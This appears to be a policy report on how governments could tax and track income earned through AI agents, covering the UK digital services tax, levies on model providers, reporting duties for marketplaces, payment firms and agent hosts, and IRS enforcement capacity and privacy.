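Under HMRC's *DST18100*, a service must meet two conditions to be a marketplace. It must enable users to sell things to other users or offer them for sale, and helping such sales must be one of its main purposes. An AI assistant that lets shops enrol and buyers check out meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much of its business is shopping. An assistant that fills in the order form on any shop's website probably fails the first condition, because the shop is not using the assistant to sell anything.

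Subscriptions to a general chatbot and charges for using a model through software appear to fall outside all three categories. In September 2026 a group of British organisations asked the government to keep the DST and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

### American threats

Extending the tax would be politically difficult, because the United States regards DSTs as discrimination against its companies. TaxWatch found that 28% of the groups that paid Britain's DST in 2023–24 had their headquarters outside the United States, although the leading American technology industry group claimed in July 2025 that companies based in the United States pay all of it. American groups may well pay most of the money. Canada cancelled its DST in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, to restart trade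 talks with the United States. India and New Zealand have also dropped theirs.

In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). By August Britain was signalling that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Trump was still warning Britain against taxing American technology companies in early December (Sarkar, 2026, *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions. Uncle Sam’s After Revenge*). Poland had decided by May to go ahead with its own tax despite the American reaction, Tax Notes International reported. Britain has promised to abolish its tax once a global agreement on taxing these companies takes effect. In December 2025 it moved its target date for that agreement from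 2024 to 2027 (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays*), but the United States has withdrawn its support for the agreement.

### Taxing AI use through model providers

Britain's DST is cheap to run because HMRC deals with a few dozen groups and needs only one total from each. That also makes the returns useless for tracing. Polyglot's return would show £85 million of UK revenue but not that the translator's agent sold €25,000 of work there, and HMRC could not calculate the second figure from the first.

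The same would be true of a tax on AI use collected by model providers. Faivre and Cen (2026) survey proposals for such taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, including taxes on computing power, AI services and tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure a model's work. They argue that governments could introduce an AI tax quickly because firms already know how to file returns and authorities know how to audit them. The British record supports this, at least for a tax on the revenue of large providers. These providers already bill customers for use, and HMRC could agree a method with each of them, as it did with the marketplaces.

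Revenue is probably a better tax base than tokens. A tax of €0.10 per million tokens would add 1% to the price of a model that costs €10 per million and double the price of one that costs €0.10. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. But AI revenue is hard to separate out when a provider sells AI as part of something else, such as a €30 office software subscription. Faivre and Cen describe a similar problem with electricity, since it is hard to tell how much of a data centre's consumption is for AI. They also warn that companies may move to countries with lower taxes or pass the cost on to customers.

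If providers passed on a 2% tax in full, it would bear almost no relation to what their customers earned:

| | Profit | Income tax at 30% | Spending on AI models | AI tax at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | €28,000 | €8,400 | €9,000 | €180 |
| Battery reseller | €2,000 | €600 | €200 | €4 |
| School | None | None | €9,000 | €180 |

The translator would pay the same €180 whether they declared every job or none. Raising the €8,400 of income tax from the model bill instead would require a 93% rate, and the school would owe €8,400 as well. A modest tax could still be worthwhile for other purposes that Faivre and Cen discuss, such as funding AI oversight or replacing some of the payroll tax lost when software takes over people's work. Neither purpose requires knowing which principal earned what.

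A high rate could make tracing harder. A principal can avoid the tax by running an open-weight model at home, and tax authorities would then lose the provider's invoices, which are some of the best evidence of how much work an agent does. Few people would switch to save €180 a year, but many would to save several thousand euros. People with undeclared sales would have a second reason to switch, because the invoices could help reveal those sales.

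Governments could design the tax to produce information as well as money. Suppose providers added 10% to every bill, and customers who gave a TIN could deduct the full amount from their income tax or claim it back. The translator would pay €900 during the year and recover it by filing a return, the school would get a refund, and only customers who stayed anonymous would bear the cost. India's withholding rules for marketplaces similarly encourage sellers to identify themselves. An agent host would have to pass the charge and the credit on to each client, or the provider's records would identify only the host. The tax authority would gain little revenue from honest customers, but it would learn who was behind the accounts and how much each spent on AI.

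## Designing a reporting duty for agent transactions

A tax on model providers could raise money without showing which principal earned what. To learn that, a tax authority needs reports from firms that see part of each principal's business. The candidates are the marketplace where an agent sells, the payment firm that handles the money, the agent host and the model provider. The table compares them on the five tests that research on tax compliance supports. Its last row shows what each could report about the translator.

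| | Marketplace | Payment firm | Agent host | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the principal | Yes, if large | Yes, if large | Doubtful if small; no if the principal owns it | Yes, if large |
| Has the principal's TIN | Usually, where the law makes it ask | Usually, where the law makes it ask | Only if a new law makes it ask | Rarely |
| Sees most of the sales | Only its own | Only those it handles | Often all of them | No |
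| Sees the costs | Its own fees | Its own fees | Its own charges and much of what the agent buys | Its own bills |
| Authority can use the report | Yes, much as it does now | Yes, much as it does now | Only with a new form and a check for duplicates | Only with a new form for costs |
| What it could report about the translator | €25,000 of sales | €10,000 of sales | Up to €40,000 of sales and €12,000 of costs | €9,000 of costs |

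Marketplaces and payment firms are the natural choice to report sales, because they handle the money and many countries already require them to report. Together they would cover €35,000 of the translator's €40,000.

### What model providers and agent hosts can see

A model provider knows how many requests an account made, when it made them, and how much text went in and out. It seldom knows whether anybody paid for the result, because the payment happens on another company's system and the agent may never send the model a record of it. Even if the text includes an agreed price, the customer may later cancel or get a refund. Many accounts also belong to agent hosts, so the provider may not know who the principal is.

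The provider also cannot infer a customer's sales from its bill, since the battery reseller has the same sales as the translator but spends €200 on AI models instead of €9,000. Legally requiring providers to search their customers' conversations for signs of sales would intrude on everybody and still produce a poor estimate. Providers are much better placed to confirm what customers spend on their AI models, which they know to the cent.

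An agent host may see far more. If it runs the translator's agent and stores its logins, it can see the marketplace account, the website's orders and the wallet, so it may be the only company able to report the stablecoin sales. But the principal is the host's customer. Leaving €5,000 out of the report would save the translator €1,500 in tax, so the translator could pay the host €500 to omit it and still be €1,000 better off. A large host would be foolish to risk its business for €500, but a small one might accept. A principal who runs the software at home is their own host, so their report would be no more independent than their tax return.

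Hosts above a certain size are still worth including, provided the authority checks their reports against those of other firms. Suppose a host reports €28,000 of sales for the translator, while the marketplace and the card processor report €35,000. The host sees all the channels, so its figure should be at least as high as theirs. The shortfall would give the authority a reason to inspect the host's other clients too. A host that left out only the wallet sales would pass this check, so the authority would also need to inspect hosts' own records occasionally.

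### What the reports would catch

Suppose that only the marketplace and the card processor report, and that the translator pays tax at 30%. The translator might file any of these returns:

| | Sales declared | Costs declared | Profit declared | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest return | €40,000 | €12,000 | €28,000 | €8,400 |
| Hides the stablecoin sales | €35,000 | €12,000 | €23,000 | €6,900 |
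| Also invents €10,000 of costs | €35,000 | €22,000 | €13,000 | €3,900 |

The authority's computer would flag neither dishonest return, because the declared sales equal the €35,000 that the two firms reported. The state loses €3,000 from the invented costs, twice what it loses from the hidden sales.

A report from the model provider would help catch the invented costs if the translator added them to the model bill. The return would claim €19,000, the provider would report €9,000, and correcting the difference would bring the tax back up to €6,900. A more careful evader would add the invented costs to proofreading by other people's agents, claiming €13,000 instead of the true €3,000. The provider's report would then match the return, and the tax would stay at €3,900. The report also cannot show whether the translator spent part of the €9,000 on private projects. It would not reveal the stablecoin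 sales either, although a large bill might raise suspicion.

To deter traders from inventing the remaining costs, a law could borrow from Germany's section 160 and allow a deduction for other agents' work only if the trader gives their principals' TINs. An invented cost of €10,000 would then show up as somebody else's income. Identifying every principal would be impractical for tiny purchases, because an agent might buy from 600 sellers at €5 each. The law could therefore let traders deduct purchases from unnamed sellers up to a limit, say 5% of declared sales. A translator who declared €35,000 could then claim €1,750 for unnamed proofreaders and would owe €7,275, unless they invented travel or laptop costs instead. An honest translator who declared everything but could name none of the proofreaders would pay €300 too much because of the limit.

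The last €5,000 is still missing. The tax return could ask for the address of every wallet that a trader's agents use. Since the blockchain is public, the authority could add up the receipts itself, leaving out transfers between the trader's own wallets. A dishonest translator would not list the wallet, but a false answer to a direct question is easier to punish than a forgotten sale. In *The Tax Information Gap at the Top*, Blank and Glogower (2023) propose a similar combination for rich Americans, in which banks would report on their accounts and the taxpayers would file a yearly statement of what they own.

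### When two firms report the same payment

Adding reporters can also make the figures less accurate, because the same income may be counted more than once. Suppose the marketplace's customers all pay by card, and the processor that handles the translator's own website also handles the marketplace. If the marketplace and the processor both report the marketplace sales, the authority receives two reports of the same €25,000 and one of the €10,000 from the website, for a total of €60,000. A translator who correctly declared €40,000 would get a letter about €20,000 of income that does not exist and a demand for €6,000 in tax. If a host also reported all €40,000, the total would rise to €100,000.

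The translator would have to prove that nothing was missing, which is hard for anyone. Frequent errors of this kind would also help evaders, because officials would learn to ignore discrepancies.

One way to avoid counting a sale twice is to have only the firm with the closest contract with the seller report it, but each firm might assume the other has done so. Another is to have both firms report every payment with a shared reference number, so that a computer can delete the duplicates, but the authority would then have to collect a record of every payment. A better way is to split the processor's yearly statement into two lines, one for the €10,000 paid to the translator directly and one for the €25,000 paid through a named marketplace. The authority would count the first line as income and use the second only to check the marketplace's report. It would also use a host's report only to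 check the others.

### How many reports, and who would read them

If ten million principals each had a business like the translator's, their agents would make 80 billion sales a year. If a marketplace and a payment firm each filed one yearly statement per principal, there would be only 20 million statements, or 30 million if model providers also confirmed costs.

In the United States, the IRS received almost 4.5 billion information returns in the year to September 2025, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* (2026). Twenty million more would add less than half a percent, while a report on each of 80 billion sales would be about 18 times the present total. The US has absorbed increases larger than twenty million before. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group wary of such reporting, puts the number of information returns in 1995 at just over a billion in *The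 Growth of Third-Party Tax Reporting to the Internal Revenue Service*. It also estimates that the temporary $5,000 threshold for Form 1099-K produced 44 million forms, compared with 16 million before.

Acting on the reports takes more work than receiving them. The IRS's matching programme for individuals closed 987,460 cases in which it had sent the taxpayer a notice, about one for every 4,500 information returns. Those cases produced $5.9 billion in tax and interest and required 1,428 full-time posts, or one post for about every 690 cases.

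Suppose one million of the ten million principals left out income that a firm had reported. With a penalty of half the evaded tax, the authority would have to catch about two-thirds of them, or 667,000, to make evasion unprofitable. At the IRS's present pace, that would take about 960 more posts. If each case involved €3,000 of tax, as when the translator omits the card sales, each post would bring in about €2 million a year. That would far exceed the cost of the post, even if business sales took several times as long to check as bank interest.

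The IRS has been losing staff. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the agency, found in its *Snapshot Report* (2026) that 31,273 employees left or agreed to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. After new hiring, staff numbers were down 28%. A third of the revenue agents, who carry out audits, had left, and the technology department had lost 42% of its people through departures and transfers. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed.

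The loss of auditors matters most for invented costs, which computer matching mostly cannot detect. TIGTA's *Major Management Challenges Facing the IRS* reports that the agency started 30% fewer audits in fiscal 2025 than in the year before. Audits collected $3.5 billion less, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The IRS closed 497,621 audits of all kinds of taxpayers that year, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. Auditing 1% of the ten million principals would take 100,000 audits, about a fifth of that number.

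Better software may make up for some of the lost staff. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told a congressional subcommittee that tools such as machine learning should supplement employees, not replace them, because experienced people have to teach the software and evaluate its output. People also have to answer taxpayers who get a letter. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, reports in the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) that staff answered 31% of calls to the telephone line for people who owe money in the 2026 filing season, and that callers who got through had waited 45 minutes on average. An honest translator who receives a mistaken demand for €6,000 might have trouble reaching anyone who could cancel it.

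The IRS already had more reports than it could use before these cuts. Accounting Today's *IRS overlooks billions in potential taxes from nonfilers* reports that, for one recent period, the IRS did not pursue 325,060 businesses that had filed no return despite a combined $203 billion of income on Forms 1099-K. TIGTA's *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS’s Approach to Nonfilers* (2026) found that potential nonfilers rose by 5.9 million between tax years 2015 and 2022 because the agency prioritized other work.

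When someone doesn't file a tax return, the IRS can construct one from information returns. This work took only 106 staff positions in fiscal 2025 and produced $2.9 billion in assessments. If a tax authority did the same for the translator using only the sales reports, the bill would be 30% of €35,000, or €10,500. The correct tax is €8,400, so the translator would have a good reason to file. But if the authority also deducted the €9,000 that the model provider reported, the bill would fall to €7,800, and the translator would save money by not filing. The authority should therefore deduct costs only when the taxpayer claims them.

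### Which details a report needs

A yearly statement from a marketplace or a payment firm could be short:

| Detail | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's name and TIN | Yes | Links the money to a taxpayer |
| Sales and refunds in each quarter | Yes | The authority can compare them with the tax return |
| Fees that the firm kept | Yes | Confirms one of the costs |
| Sales by customer's country, if known | Yes | VAT often depends on it |
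| Account or wallet that received the money | Yes | May expose a straw principal or an undeclared wallet |
| Amounts that another firm also reports | Yes, on a separate line | Prevents double counting |
| Agent identifier | Only if there is no TIN | A TIN already identifies the taxpayer |
| Whether software did the work | No | Income tax does not depend on it, and the firm often cannot tell |
| Individual jobs, customers' names and messages | No | The authority can ask for them in a particular case |

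The duty should cover every seller, because the reports would not include whether software did the work. If it applied only to agents' sales, sellers would claim that a human had done the work. Reporting every seller's payments also means that the marketplace doesn't have to decide what counts as an agent.

Agent identifiers would make the yearly statements much longer and add very little information. If each of the ten million principals ran 300 copies of an agent, and two firms listed each copy's sales separately, the authority would receive 600 lines a year for one translator, all leading to the same tax bill. Across all principals, it would receive six billion lines a year, more than all the information returns the IRS gets now.

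An agent identifier is more useful when the TIN is missing or wrong. If the marketplace reports €25,000 and the processor €10,000 under the same identifier, the authority can see that one unidentified seller took in €35,000 and ask the registry who the seller is. This would not work with pairwise pseudonyms, because each firm would have a different pseudonym for the same agent.

The reporting duty also has to handle changes of owner. If the translator sells the agent and its marketplace account to a friend in June, the taxpayer changes but the identifier may stay the same. The marketplace then has to get the friend's TIN and split the year's sales at the transfer date. The registry's record of when each binding began and ended could settle a dispute about that date.

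Agent identifiers also help in disputes and claims for harm, where a court may need to know which of a principal's agents acted. Marketplaces and hosts should therefore keep the identifier with the order number in their own transaction records, where a court can obtain it, and leave it out of the yearly statement.

### Privacy and the burden on small traders

Blank and Glogower argue that American reporting rules depend too much on specific activities, such as paying wages or interest. People who earn their money in other ways, many of them rich, avoid this reporting. Blank and Glogower would add rules based on who the taxpayer is. Once a person's income reached a threshold, such as $2 million in the previous year, banks would report the total amounts going into and out of that person's accounts.

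No one could avoid such a rule by changing their kind of business, which is an advantage when agents can change what they sell overnight. But a $2 million threshold would miss the translator and most other small principals, and a much lower one would be unpopular. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed that banks report the flows through any account with more than $600 a year, and later raised the figure to $10,000. Legislators, taxpayers and banks opposed the plan, and it never made it into the legislation that Congress considered. Account flows are also a poor measure of income. If the translator moved €10,000 from savings into the business account, the bank would report €45,000 coming in when only €35,000 came from sales.

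Layser (2024), in *Privacy and Tax Information Collection*, replies that Blank and Glogower overlook how their plan would reduce privacy. She objects, for example, that it would force people to reveal financial information to third parties. A similar objection applies to making model providers collect a TIN from every customer, since most customers sell nothing. Providers could instead confirm costs only for customers who supply a TIN in order to deduct them. Layser suggests similar incentives, including a tax credit for tenants who report their rent, which would show the tax authority what landlords earn. She accepts that incentives may work less well than compulsory reporting.

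Layser also objects to collecting kinds of data that income tax has not normally required. This objection applies strongly to agents' logs, which can include customers' private documents, but not to yearly sales totals, which marketplaces and card processors already report.

Her remaining objection, that larger collections of data are more dangerous if stolen, has grown stronger since she wrote. In *Major Management Challenges Facing the IRS*, TIGTA found that some employees who had accepted an offer to resign still had access to the IRS's network or sensitive systems while on leave. The National Taxpayers Union points out that an IRS contractor leaked tax data to the press in 2019 and that the agency once posted 120,000 taxpayers' personal information on its website.

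Governments may also use tax data for purposes other than tax. A 2025 agreement let the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, check names and addresses against tax records. AM 920 The Answer's *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* reports that ICE asked for the addresses of more than 1.2 million people and received about 47,000, and that inconsistent formatting led to questionable matches. Even an immigrant living in the country legally, whose agent sells translations, might stop giving marketplaces a TIN for fear of such a match. A law on agents' income should therefore forbid using the reports for anything but tax.

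Layser asks legislators to decide whether better enforcement under Blank and Glogower's plan is worth the loss of privacy, but she does not reject the plan. For agents, the loss is probably justified if the authority receives two or three yearly totals per principal, but probably not if it receives 8,000 individual sales or the logs behind them, since those records would add little to an income tax assessment.

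Yearly totals also make less work for small traders, who have to check each statement against their own accounts and may have to pay an accountant to correct a mistake. A threshold would exempt the smallest traders, but if it applied to each firm separately, an agent could stay below it by selling through many firms. Firms could instead report anyone who received at least €500, and the authority could delete the statements of people whose total across all firms was below €2,000. To hide €40,000, an agent would then have to divide its sales among more than 80 firms. The authority would still hold some data on very small sellers for a short time, which would reduce their privacy.

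Detailed records could stay with the marketplaces and hosts. An inspector would get them only for a named taxpayer and a stated reason. A court would have to approve any request about people the authority could not yet name, such as all the clients of one host. The customer in Porto could ask a court for the records of a single order. An independent body should be able to examine the authority's requests, because an agency may not keep track of them. The IRS office responsible for agreements to share tax data was unaware of 30 agreements that other parts of the agency had made, according to TIGTA.
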